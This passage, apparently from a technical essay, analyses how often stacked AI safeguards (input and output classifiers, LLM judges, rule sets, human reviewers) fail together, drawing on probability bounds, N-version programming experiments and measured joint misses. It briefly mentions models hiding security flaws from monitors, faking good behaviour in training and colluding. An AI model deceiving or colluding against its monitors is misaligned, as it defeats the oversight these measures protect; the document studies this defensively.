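Strong positive dependence among the largest losses can lower the upper bound considerably. Puccetti and colleagues take five risks of this kind, whose total has a worst-case 99% Value-at-Risk of 84.44. They then assume that large losses coincide at least as often as in a standard model of joint extremes with a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1) of 0.67. The upper bound drops to 60.27, and with a tau of 0.9 it drops to 49.17, close to the lockstep value of 45. If they assume only that dependence is positive, their method gives 107.38, which is higher than the bound they started with, so it is useless. Their method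 does not always find the best possible bound, so this does not prove that knowing the sign has no effect. Information about dependence among ordinary losses alone, however strong, does not improve the bound their method gives.

Strong dependence would help the voting classifiers for a similar reason. If all three missed exactly the same requests, 10% of harmful requests would get through instead of the worst-case 15%.

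### Working backwards from a joint failure rate

Knowing that dependence is positive lowers an upper bound by far the most when an evaluator knows the joint failure rate and wants to know the failure rate of a single safeguard. Suppose a developer has tested the input classifier alone and found that it misses 5% of harmful requests. Testers who attacked the complete system with the same mix of requests got 0.1% of them past both classifiers. Nobody has tested the output classifier alone.

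Rearranging J ≥ p₁p₂ gives

p₂ ≤ J/p₁ = 0.1%/5% = 2%.

If the sign of the dependence is unknown, p₂ is limited only by the fact that the share of requests both classifiers catch cannot be negative, which gives p₂ ≤ 1 − p₁ + J, or 95.1%. Out of 10,000 requests, the output classifier would reach this limit if it caught 490 of the 500 that get past the input classifier and missed the other 9,510. Knowing that dependence is positive rules out this case and lowers the upper bound from 95.1% to 2%.

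The ratio J/p₁ is the output classifier's miss rate in the live system. Under positive dependence, the classifier's overall miss rate is at most this ratio. A developer can use this limit to judge how much protection would remain if the input classifier went offline. At most 2% of harmful requests would get through, provided that the mix of requests stayed the same.

Dividing by a small failure rate magnifies any error in J. If the true joint rate is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the limit on p₂ is 4%. Joint failures are also easy to undercount because nothing in the system flagged them. When the evaluator has a range for each rate, dividing the upper end for J by the lower end for p₁ gives a safe limit. With J between 0.05% and 0.2% and p₁ between 4% and 6%, the output classifier misses at most 5%.

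### Coding the events

All of these results depend on which events the word "positive" refers to. Suppose that one vendor's log records a 1 when its classifier misses a harmful request, while the other vendor's log records a 1 when its classifier blocks one. An analyst who finds a positive correlation between the two columns has found that the second classifier tends to block what the first one misses. In symbols, the probability that the first misses and the second blocks is p₁ − J, and positive dependence between those two events means that

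p₁ − J ≥ p₁(1 − p₂), which rearranges to J ≤ p₁p₂.

The misses are therefore negatively dependent, and the upper bound on joint failure in the running example falls from 2% to 0.1%. Reversing the coding of one column changes the sign of φ but not its size. Reversing both columns restores the original sign, so two classifiers' blocks are positively dependent exactly when their misses are. Scores can cause the same sign reversal, since one classifier may give high scores to harmful requests and another to harmless ones.

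It is dangerous to read a negative φ from mismatched logs as evidence that the misses are negatively dependent. Suppose the failure rates are 5% and 2% and the failures are nested. Then φ between the misses is 0.62, but the mismatched logs give −0.62. An analyst who took that at face value would report a joint failure rate of at most 0.1% when the true rate is 2%. Checking the possible range of φ would catch this error, because φ between misses cannot fall below −0.033 at these failure rates. A correlation of −0.02 would pass that check, so the analyst has to confirm how each log codes its events.

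## What would negative dependence prove?

If the two classifiers' misses are negatively dependent, at most 0.1% of harmful requests get past both, instead of at most 2%. A developer might aim for negative dependence by training the output classifier on requests that the input classifier tends to miss, but showing that this worked takes far more testing than measuring the two failure rates does.

Reversing the inequality in Lehmann's definition of positive quadrant dependence gives negative quadrant dependence:

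P(X ≤ x, Y ≤ y) ≤ P(X ≤ x) P(Y ≤ y) for all x and y.

Under negative dependence, two low scores, or two high ones, coincide at most as often as they would under independence. Pemantle (1999) points out in *Towards a theory of negative dependence* that, for two yes/no variables, this is equivalent to a correlation of zero or less. For two misses, this means φ ≤ 0, or equivalently J ≤ p₁p₂. Stronger definitions add nothing for a single pair. Dubhashi, Priebe and Ranjan (1996) show in *Negative Dependence Through the FKG Inequality* that even negative association, a stronger property that matters for larger stacks, is equivalent to negative correlation for two yes/no variables.

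The joint failure rate of two negatively dependent safeguards therefore satisfies

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ J ≤ p₁p₂.

Independent failures reach the upper limit, p₁p₂. Failures that overlap as little as possible reach the lower limit, and they count as negatively dependent because p₁ + p₂ − 1 is never more than p₁p₂. Tightening either limit therefore requires further information.

Negative dependence lowers the upper limit on joint failure because it rules out nested failure, unless one safeguard misses everything or the other misses nothing. In the running example, at most 10 of 10,000 harmful requests get past both safeguards under negative dependence, compared with 200 under nested failure.

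Knowing that dependence is negative would rule out the 95% of the original range of joint failure rates that positive dependence would keep. This share grows as the safeguards improve. For two layers that each miss one request in a thousand, knowing that dependence is negative lowers the upper bound on joint failure from one in a thousand to one in a million.

Knowing that dependence is negative also means that improving the weaker safeguard lowers the upper bound. Reducing the input classifier's miss rate from 5% to 3% lowers the bound from 0.1% to 0.06%, but would not change it if the sign were unknown. If the evaluator has only a range for each rate, multiplying the upper ends gives a safe limit. With 4% to 6% for the input classifier and 1% to 3% for the output classifier, joint failure is at most 0.18%, compared with 3% when the sign is unknown.

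When a single miss is enough to cause harm, negative dependence raises the risk, because misses that rarely coincide are spread over more requests. Negative dependence narrows the range for the chance that at least one classifier misses from 5%–7% to 6.9%–7%.

### How negative does it have to be?

Independence is the boundary case of negative dependence, and it gives a joint failure rate of 0.1%, the product of the individual rates. A developer who has shown only that dependence is negative therefore can't claim an upper bound below 0.1%.

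Lowering the bound further requires evidence of how strong the negative dependence is. In the running example, joint failure is at most about 0.07% if φ is at most −0.01, and at most about 0.04% if φ is at most −0.02. Joint failure is zero when φ is at its minimum of −0.033.

An evaluator who narrowly fails to prove negative dependence loses little, because nearly all of the benefit comes from ruling out strong positive dependence. If the evaluator can show only that φ is at most +0.01, joint failure is at most about 0.13%, still some fifteen times lower than 2%.

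### Three layers that are independent in pairs

With more than two layers, checking every pair is not enough. The arrangement that earlier separated the two versions of positive orthant dependence shows this too. Layers A and B each miss half of all harmful requests, independently of each other, and layer C misses a request exactly when A and B agree on it:

| Share of harmful requests | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
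|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | misses | misses | misses |
| 25% | misses | catches | catches |
| 25% | catches | misses | catches |
| 25% | catches | catches | misses |

Each layer misses 50% and each pair jointly misses 25%, so every pair is independent and passes the test for negative dependence. But all three layers jointly miss 25%, twice the 12.5% obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates.

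Negative dependence in every pair does give some protection. A request that gets past all the layers gets past each pair of them, so joint failure is at most the smallest pairwise product, which comes from the two best layers. A third layer then need not lower the bound at all. Take the running example with the human reviewer who misses 10% of requests, and suppose 10,000 harmful requests divide as follows:

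| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| All three layers miss | 10 |
| Only the input classifier misses | 490 |
| Only the output classifier misses | 190 |
| Only the reviewer misses | 990 |
| No layer misses | 8,320 |

The two classifiers' misses are independent, and the reviewer's misses are negatively correlated with those of each classifier, so no pair is positively correlated. But the reviewer misses all ten requests that get past both classifiers, so joint failure stays at 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% product of the three miss rates.

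The gap grows with the number of layers. In the earlier stack, ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1. If all ten fail together on 1% of cases and each fails alone on a further 9%, every pair is exactly independent, but the stack still fails as often as the single technique it was compared with.

### What yields the full product

The condition has to cover all the layers at once. Joag-Dev and Proschan (1985), in *A Negative Result About Some Concepts of Negative Dependence*, define negative upper orthant dependence by the requirement that

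P(Y₁ > c₁, …, Yₙ > cₙ) ≤ P(Y₁ > c₁) × … × P(Yₙ > cₙ)

at all thresholds. If Yᵢ is 1 when layer i misses and 0 when it catches, thresholds between 0 and 1 give

J ≤ p₁p₂…pₙ.

The condition also covers every smaller group of layers, because setting a layer's threshold below zero drops that layer from both sides.

Negative lower orthant dependence replaces "greater than" with "at most" inside each probability. With the same coding, it limits how often all the layers succeed together, but not how often they all fail together. The two conditions are equivalent for two variables, but with three or more, neither implies the other. For example, layers A, B and C never all catch the same request, and each pair jointly catches 25% of requests, so the lower condition holds even though joint failure is twice the product of their individual miss rates. If a log records catches as 1 instead of misses,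 the two conditions swap roles, and an evaluator who checks the wrong one has not established a limit on joint failure.

Negative association gives both conditions. *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications* (Joag-Dev and Proschan, 1983) defines variables as negatively associated if, for every two groups of them with no variable in common, any non-decreasing function of one group and any non-decreasing function of the other have a covariance of zero or less. The layer-by-layer argument that led from positive association to the product works here with the inequality reversed, because "layer 1 misses" and "layers 2 to n all miss" depend on separate groups, so J ≤ p₁p₂…pₙ.

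Non-decreasing functions of separate groups of negatively associated variables are also negatively associated, a further property that Joag-Dev and Proschan single out as especially useful. So if the layers' scores are negatively associated, their misses are too, whatever cut-offs the developers choose.

The table compares what each kind of knowledge gives for three stacks: the running example with the reviewer, the three prompt-injection layers from Darapaneni and colleagues, and the ten techniques.

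| Knowledge of dependence | Misses of 2%, 5% and 10% | Misses of 30%, 40% and 50% | Ten layers missing 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 2% | 0 to 30% | 0 to 10% |
| Positive association | 0.01% to 2% | 6% to 30% | 0.00000001% to 10% |
| Every pair negatively dependent | 0 to 0.1% | 0 to 12% | 0 to 1% |
| Negative association | 0 to 0.01% | 0 to 6% | 0 to 0.00000001% |

Only in the bottom row does every extra layer lower the upper bound.

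### Why negative dependence is harder to define and sustain

*Association of Random Variables, with Applications* defines positive association by an inequality on the covariance of two functions, both of which may use all the variables. Reversing the inequality would produce a condition that almost no variables satisfy, because any variable that varies has a positive covariance with itself. Negative association therefore requires the two functions to use groups with no variable in common.

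Nested failure also has no general opposite. Any number of variables can rise together, but three cannot each move opposite to the other two. If A's score always rises as B's falls, and B's always rises as C's falls, then A's and C's scores rise together. *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (Puccetti and Wang, 2015) traces this result for continuous variables to Dall'Aglio (1959) and concludes that, for three or more variables, no notion of extreme negative dependence keeps all the useful properties of the two-variable case.

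Arithmetic also limits how negative a large set of correlations can be. The number of layers that miss a given request has a variance, and no variance is below zero. If n layers have the same failure rate and every pair has the same φ, this requires

φ ≥ −1/(n − 1).

The limit is −0.5 for three layers, about −0.11 for ten and about −0.01 for a hundred. Positive φ has no such limit and can be 1 for every pair, however many layers there are.

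These limits hardly matter for a short stack of good safeguards. Puccetti and Wang give the condition under which no two failures need ever coincide. For layers that usually succeed, the condition is that their failure rates add up to at most 1. Twenty layers that each miss 5% of requests could all miss different ones, but a twenty-first would have to overlap with another. The limits start to matter with far fewer layers for classifier scores, which are usually close to continuous, than for rare misses.

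A more practical difficulty is that plausible reasons to expect negative dependence may not produce it. One such reason is competition for a fixed resource, where whatever one layer gets, the others lose. Joag-Dev and Proschan start with two heirs, Peter and Paul, who divide a fortune, and ask what happens when Mary joins them. In one of their examples, three independent amounts have the same distribution on the values 0, 2 and 3, and happen to total 6. If the three values are equally likely, four divisions are equally likely: 2–2–2, 0–3–3, 3–0–3 and 3–3–0.

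These numbers could also be the units of effort a developer spends on three layers for each type of harmful request, with a layer missing any type for which it gets two units or fewer. All three layers miss the types for which effort is divided evenly, and exactly one layer misses each of the other types. The layers fail together in the same pattern as layers A, B and C, and the probability that all three fail is again twice the product of their individual failure probabilities. But the correlation between any two layers' effort is −0.5, the lowest possible value when all three correlations are equal.

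A fixed total does produce negative association if the independent amounts have log-concave distributions. For whole-number amounts, this means that there are no gaps between possible values, and that the square of each value's probability is at least the product of its two neighbours' probabilities. The example breaks this condition because no layer ever gets exactly one unit. An evaluator who relies on a fixed budget therefore needs to know how the developer divides it.

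Checking the joint outcomes directly is harder too. For positive dependence there is a convenient test. Take any two patterns of misses, x and y, and form two more: the pattern containing every miss that is in either, written x ∨ y, and the pattern containing only the misses they share, written x ∧ y. If

P(x ∨ y) P(x ∧ y) ≥ P(x) P(y)

for every x and y, the misses are positively associated. Mathematicians call this result the FKG theorem. Pemantle, surveying the field in 1999, found no comparable theory for negative dependence. The reversed inequality does not imply negative association, and it can fail as soon as one variable drops out of the list.

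For example, suppose layer A misses half of all harmful requests, and layers B and C catch all of those. Of the requests A catches, B and C each miss 20%, independently. No request gets past all three layers, so they satisfy the reversed inequality. If A goes offline, B and C each miss 10% of all harmful requests, but both miss the same 2%, which is twice the product of their individual miss rates. A developer who tested only the complete stack for the reversed inequality would not learn that B and C are positively dependent.

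Negative association still holds when a layer is removed, but it can fail among the requests that one layer misses, which are the only ones that later layers see in a live system. In an example from Pemantle, with its free parameter set to 0.001, three negatively associated layers face 4,021 requests, and the layer in front misses 1,021 of them. Each of the other two misses 11 of those 1,021, and they both miss one of the same requests, whereas independence would give about 0.12 joint misses. Multiplying the miss rates on live traffic would understate joint failure by a factor of about eight.

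## Why do safeguards tend to fail together, and can they be built to fail apart?

Two classifiers that don't influence each other can still tend to miss the same requests if some requests are hard for both. Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this in the 1980s, when many of them hoped to make critical software more reliable through N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system follows the majority.

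### Requests that are hard for both

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treated separately written programs as a random sample from all the programs a development process could have produced. The same model fits two classifiers that a company builds separately but in the same way. For each harmful request x, let the request's difficulty, θ(x), be the probability that a classifier built this way misses it.

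The process's average failure rate is the average difficulty, E[θ]. Two separately built classifiers both miss request x with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all requests gives an expected joint failure rate of

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The probability that both classifiers fail is the product of their failure rates plus the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every request is equally hard. When difficulty varies, the classifiers fail together more often over the whole mix of requests than the product predicts, even though they fail independently on any given request.

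The size of the excess depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. The table shows four processes that each produce classifiers with an average failure rate of 5%:

| Where the misses fall | Expected joint failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5% of every kind of request | 0.25% |
| 8% of one half of requests, 2% of the other half | 0.34% |
| 50% of one tenth of requests, none of the rest | 2.5% |
| All of one twentieth of requests, none of the rest | 5% |

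The top row shows independent failures and the bottom row shows nested failures, so shared difficulty alone can produce any joint failure probability that positive dependence allows.

The formula gives an average over all the pairs the process could produce, so two particular classifiers can still fail together at a rate below the product of their individual failure rates. Knowing only that two classifiers came from the same process therefore gives an evaluator reason to expect positive dependence, but doesn't prove it.

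### Methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to components built by different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the expected joint failure rate is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, the covariance between two methods' miss rates can be negative. If method A does well on the requests that method B finds hard, and the reverse, the probability that both fail is lower than the product of their average miss rates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which applies these models to AI systems that write, defend and attack software, shows that this cannot happen if both miss rates rise with some common underlying difficulty, because Chebyshev's inequality then makes the covariance zero or positive.

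Suppose half of all harmful requests in the running example are hidden in fictional stories and half are in encoded text. The input classifier tends to flag encoded text but often misses requests hidden in stories. The output classifier catches dangerous instructions inside a story but misses more of them when the answer is also encoded. Within each kind of request, the two classifiers' misses are independent.

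| | Stories | Encoded text | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier misses | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| Output classifier misses | 0.5% | 3.5% | 2% |
| **Both miss** | 0.04% | 0.07% | **0.055%** |
| Output classifier misses, rates swapped | 3.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| **Both miss, rates swapped** | 0.28% | 0.01% | **0.145%** |

Two safeguards with overall failure rates of 5% and 2% would fail together 0.1% of the time if they were independent. With those same overall rates, they fail together 0.055% of the time when their weaknesses are opposite and 0.145% when their weaknesses match. The difference looks negligible when measured by φ, which is about −0.015 in the first case and +0.015 in the second.

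Opposite weaknesses also limit what an attacker gains by changing the mix of requests. Someone who sends only encoded text gets 0.07% of requests past both classifiers. With the rates swapped, someone who sends only stories gets 0.28% past them. These results assume that the classifiers' misses are independent within each kind of request. If the misses were nested instead, joint failure would be 1.25% even with opposite weaknesses.

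Using two different methods is not always better than using the better method twice. Two separately built classifiers that both have the output classifier's profile, missing 0.5% of one kind and 3.5% of the other, jointly miss 0.0625%, which is almost as good as the pair with opposite weaknesses and less than half the rate of the pair with matching ones. In general, however, a mixed pair's joint failure rate is at most the average of the rates for two A's and for two B's, because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative. Two classifiers with the input classifier's profile would jointly miss 0.34%, so the average here is about 0.2%. A developer who can't tell which method is better should therefore mix them, but one who can tell has to compare mixing them with using the better one twice.

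### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, because a common set might have filtered out faults the programs shared.

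The 27 resulting programs then ran on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had been tested several million times.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If failures were independent, the separate failure rates would give about 126 joint failures, which is about 100 standard deviations below the observed count.

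Some pairs of programs had nested failures. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from Irvine failed on all 323 of those inputs and on 613 others. Under independence, the expected number of joint failures for that pair is 0.3. Another Virginia program failed 71 times, and two Irvine programs each failed on all 71 of those inputs. These three cross-university pairs sat exactly at the upper Fréchet bound. Many other pairs never failed together, but this is no evidence of negative dependence, because for every such pair of programs from the two universities, the expected number of joint failures under independence is also less than one.

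Some programmers had made the same mistake. A program can tell that three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. A shared mistake doesn't always produce so much overlap. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer works with limited precision. That mistake caused 71 to 206 failures per program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs.

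About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson considered was that some parts of any problem are harder than others for everyone, which is the mechanism in the 1985 model. They limited their conclusion to this one application and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Their programs were also small, at most about a thousand lines.

### The dispute over the experiment

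Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quoted these objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that the students had worked without a proper development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They cited their own study of six programs developed under a stricter process, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

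Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because programs can fail on the same input through quite different faults, as several of theirs did. The Los Angeles study had reported neither failure rates nor a test of independence. Knight and Leveson also thought its 64-page specification reduced diversity because it prescribed the algorithms. They cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of their critics and which also found dependent failures.

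That is one side's account of the dispute. Still, the critics needed failure data to support their main claim that a better process would have produced independent failures, and according to the reply, they had not published any. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later examined the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor changes in the development environment would do little to prevent correlated failures. Littlewood and Miller's model allows a negative covariance for larger changes, such as a different method of solving the problem.

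### Repeating the experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI systems instead of students. They used 23 language models across five coding agents, which are tools that let a language model write, run and correct code. Each model wrote one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 versions, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

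On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the programming language or the agent often made no difference. Among pairs where both versions failed at least once, 81 of the 146 pairs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents.

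Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle also contains them, so these versions wrongly reported that the points did not fit. Some of the remaining failures came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle, where the reading used in the reference program counted as correct.

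Ron and colleagues still consider N-version programming useful, since 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios of versions never failed under majority voting. Much of that success has little to do with diversity, because 10,296 of the trios include at least two of the 27 flawless versions and so always get the right answer. Of the other 7,000 trios, only 1,548 never failed.

The pattern also appears outside missile interception. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the share was 71.8%.

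Using different models helped only partly. Voting among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% when the programs came from at least two models. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. Nogueira and colleagues measured the overlap between two programs in standard deviations above what independence predicts. The average was 0.80 for the least correlated pair of models they report and 2.40 for the most correlated. Even the least correlated pair was therefore some way from independence, and further still from negative dependence.

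Where researchers have measured correlations between actual safeguards, those measurements are better evidence than these experiments, because the programs tested were not safeguards. But the experiments do show that a developer can vary the author, the language and the vendor and still get the same mistakes.

### What AI safeguards have in common

AI safeguards have more in common than the students did. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems in a software pipeline can share: training data, the underlying model, the training procedure and vendor, the surrounding tools, the way they check, and the standard they check against. The article reports no experiment, but most of the list applies directly to safeguards.

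Developers often make a classifier by further training an existing language model, the base model. If both classifiers start from the same base model, they are not separate draws in the sense of Eckhardt and Lee. Both can inherit a weakness specific to that base model and miss a request that classifiers built on most other models would catch. The probability that both fail can then exceed the product of their separate failure probabilities by more than the variance of difficulty. The poor results from voting among programs written by a single model fit this explanation.

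Buying the second classifier from another vendor solves only part of the problem. Ghanem points out that vendors train on overlapping public text, so their models can have the same gaps. If a trick for getting past classifiers is missing from public collections of harmful requests, it probably won't be in either model's training data.

Graders are another shared component. Developers may use one language model to label the training examples for both classifiers. If that model mislabels a certain kind of encoded request as harmless, both classifiers learn to let it through. If the same model also grades the test results, it counts those requests as correct passes. The measured individual and joint failure rates are then too low, and running more tests with the same grader will not correct them.

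Safeguards can also depend on the same assumption about the model they protect against. An output classifier and a human reviewer who read the same answer both depend on any harm being visible in it. If the model has learned to hide a security flaw in otherwise ordinary code, both may miss it, even though a person and a classifier have little else in common.

The most promising way to build safeguards that fail apart is therefore to change how they check, not only who supplies them. Ghanem recommends tools that apply fixed rules or mathematical proof. These tools do not inherit a learned model's blind spots for the faults they cover, but they can miss others. The text-matching rules that Yang tested missed more than half of the dangerous actions in a domain they did not target. Ghanem also suggests that human reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's verdict, since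 a reviewer who sees the verdict first may adopt its mistakes. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis with only indirect support so far.

### Alignment techniques that fail under the same conditions

Some safeguards work by shaping the model itself. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven such alignment techniques and asks under which of seven conditions each might fail. Five of the techniques are enough to show the pattern:

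- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback uses ratings from another model, which follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training has a weaker supervisor train a more capable model.
- Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them.

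| Condition under which the technique may fail | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept extra cost for safety | no | no | no | unclear | no |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
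| Training on a narrow bad task spoils behaviour generally | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and human feedback is vulnerable to five of them. A developer who combines these three techniques adds little protection against any of those five. Debate and representation engineering share only one confirmed weakness, the one in the table's bottom row, so the paper recommends research on combining them. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

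Two researchers made these judgements in what they call an exploratory analysis, and their paper is inconsistent about some of them. For iterated amplification, in which a person repeatedly splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, the text describes deception and collusion as risks, but the summary table marks the technique as safe from both. A "yes" in the table means only that failure has a non-negligible chance under that condition. Two techniques with the same column of answers could still fail on different occasions, so the table can't be used to calculate a joint failure rate.

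### Dependence that comes from the evaluator's uncertainty

Several of these conditions do not vary from one request to the next. For example, nobody yet knows whether models learn early to fake good behaviour. If an evaluator is unsure about something that affects both safeguards, their failures are positively dependent under the evaluator's probabilities, even if they would be independent once the evaluator knew the answer.

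Attacker skill is a simple case. Suppose an evaluator thinks a system is equally likely to face skilled or unskilled attackers. At either level of skill, the two classifiers' misses are independent.

| | Unskilled attackers | Skilled attackers | Evaluator's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier misses | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Output classifier misses | 0.4% | 3.6% | 2% |
| Both miss | 0.004% | 0.324% | 0.164% |

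The evaluator's failure probabilities are still 5% and 2%, but the probability of joint failure is 0.164%, not the 0.1% that independence would give. The excess is the covariance of the two miss rates across possible levels of attacker skill, which is positive because skilled attackers do better against both classifiers.

One classifier's failure is also evidence about the attackers. After the input classifier misses one request, the probability that the attackers are skilled rises from 50% to 90%, because skilled attackers cause nine times as many misses. The probability that the output classifier misses the same request then rises from 2% to about 3.3%.

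The arithmetic is the same as for stories and encoded text, but in that example the traffic contained both kinds of request, so a large enough sample would have revealed the true joint failure rate. Here the system will face only one type of attacker, so the true rate will be either 0.004% or 0.324%. The evaluator's 0.164% is an average of the two. Testing with unskilled attackers, however extensive, measures only the left-hand column.

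This kind of uncertainty can cancel the benefit of giving safeguards different weaknesses. Suppose the developer gives the classifiers opposite weaknesses, which reduce joint failure by 45% at each level of skill, as they did for stories and encoded text. The evaluator's probability of joint failure is then about 0.09%, only a tenth below the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the two overall probabilities. If the developer has shown only that the misses are negatively dependent at each level of skill, the evaluator's upper bound is 0.164%. To use 0.1% as the upper bound, the evaluator would need the misses to be negatively dependent overall, after allowing for uncertainty about who the attackers are.

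## What has been measured on AI safeguards?

Two studies from 2026 measured joint failure directly, one for checks on AI agents' actions and the other for defences around chat models. More studies have measured how often different language models make the same mistakes, which matters because many safeguards are language models.

Dividing φ by its maximum shows where a joint failure rate lies between the independence product and the upper Fréchet bound. Both have the same square root in their formulas, so it cancels and leaves

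φ/φ_max = (J − p₁p₂) / (min(p₁, p₂) − p₁p₂).

The ratio is 0 when J equals the product and 1 when the failures are nested.

### Rules and language-model judges

Yang tested five checks, each of which sees an action that an AI agent proposes and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block, or review, which passes the decision to a human. One check is the text-matching layer mentioned earlier, a set of 174 rules. The other four are language models prompted to act as judges. They are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, a Haiku, a Sonnet and an Opus. All five checks gave verdicts on the same 1,119 actions. The correct verdict for 560 of them was block.

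Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions (10.5%). If their misses were independent, they would share about six (1.1%), but they shared 29 (5.2%). The rules missed 75 actions (13.4%) and shared seven misses with Opus (1.3%), close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang's counts for all ten pairs, with the two reference points added, are as follows. A review verdict counts as a catch here.

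| Pair | Joint misses under independence | Observed joint misses | Upper Fréchet bound | Position between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.0 | 49 | 59 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 72% |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.0 | 43 | 59 | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 1.4 | 5 | 8 | 55% |
| Haiku and Opus | 6.2 | 29 | 59 | 43% |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 8 | 13% |
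| Rules and Haiku | 7.9 | 9 | 59 | 2% |
| Rules and Opus | 7.9 | 7 | 59 | below the product |
| Rules and Sonnet | 12.7 | 10 | 75 | below the product |

The median φ is 0.34 for the six pairs of judges and 0.002 for the four pairs that include the rules. All six judge pairs show statistically significant positive dependence, and none of the rule pairs does.

Raw φ understates how much GPT-5.5's misses overlap with Haiku's. The pair's φ is only 0.25, but GPT-5.5 misses so few actions that the highest possible value is 0.35. Haiku misses six of the eight actions that GPT-5.5 misses.

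Using judges from different vendors did little to reduce the correlation between their misses. Yang later ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as a fifth judge on two of the three collections of actions. With review verdicts counted as misses, its φ with the other four judges was between 0.40 and 0.50, about the same as for two judges from one vendor. Its φ with the rules was 0.06.

Improving one layer didn't necessarily help either. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's misses from 78 to 62, again with review verdicts counted as misses. The product of the failure rates fell by a fifth, but the number of actions that got past the rules and any three judges stayed the same. All four judges had already caught nearly every action the new rules caught.

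### How many independent layers is a stack worth?

Yang summarises each stack by its number of multiplication-equivalent layers,

n = ln J / ln g,

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' failure rates. This is the number of independent layers, each with failure rate g, that would give the observed joint failure rate. For Haiku and Opus, n is 1.32, because 0.105 raised to the power 1.32 is about 0.052. Together they give as much protection as one and a third independent judges.

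Independence makes n equal to the number of layers. Its minimum, at nested failure, is

ln min(p₁, p₂) / ln g,

which is 1 if the two failure rates are equal and more if they differ. In the running example, n is 2 under independence and 1.13 under nested failure. A stack with very unequal layers can therefore score well above 1 even if the weaker layer catches nothing that the better one misses.

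With review verdicts counted as misses, Yang found that two judges were worth between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, where nested failure would give between 1.02 and 1.17. The rules and one judge were worth between 1.86 and 2.09, where nested failure would give between 1.01 and 1.09. (A value above 2 means that joint failure was below the product.)

The product of the failure rates is much further off in larger stacks. All four judges missed the same 19 of 560 actions (3.4%). Multiplying their failure rates, which assumes independence, predicts 0.16 shared misses. The actual number is over a hundred times higher, but well below the upper bound of 55, the number that GPT-5.5 missed. The rules caught 17 of the 19 remaining actions, about as many as their overall failure rate would suggest, so they are a useful addition to the judges.

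### Counting escalations

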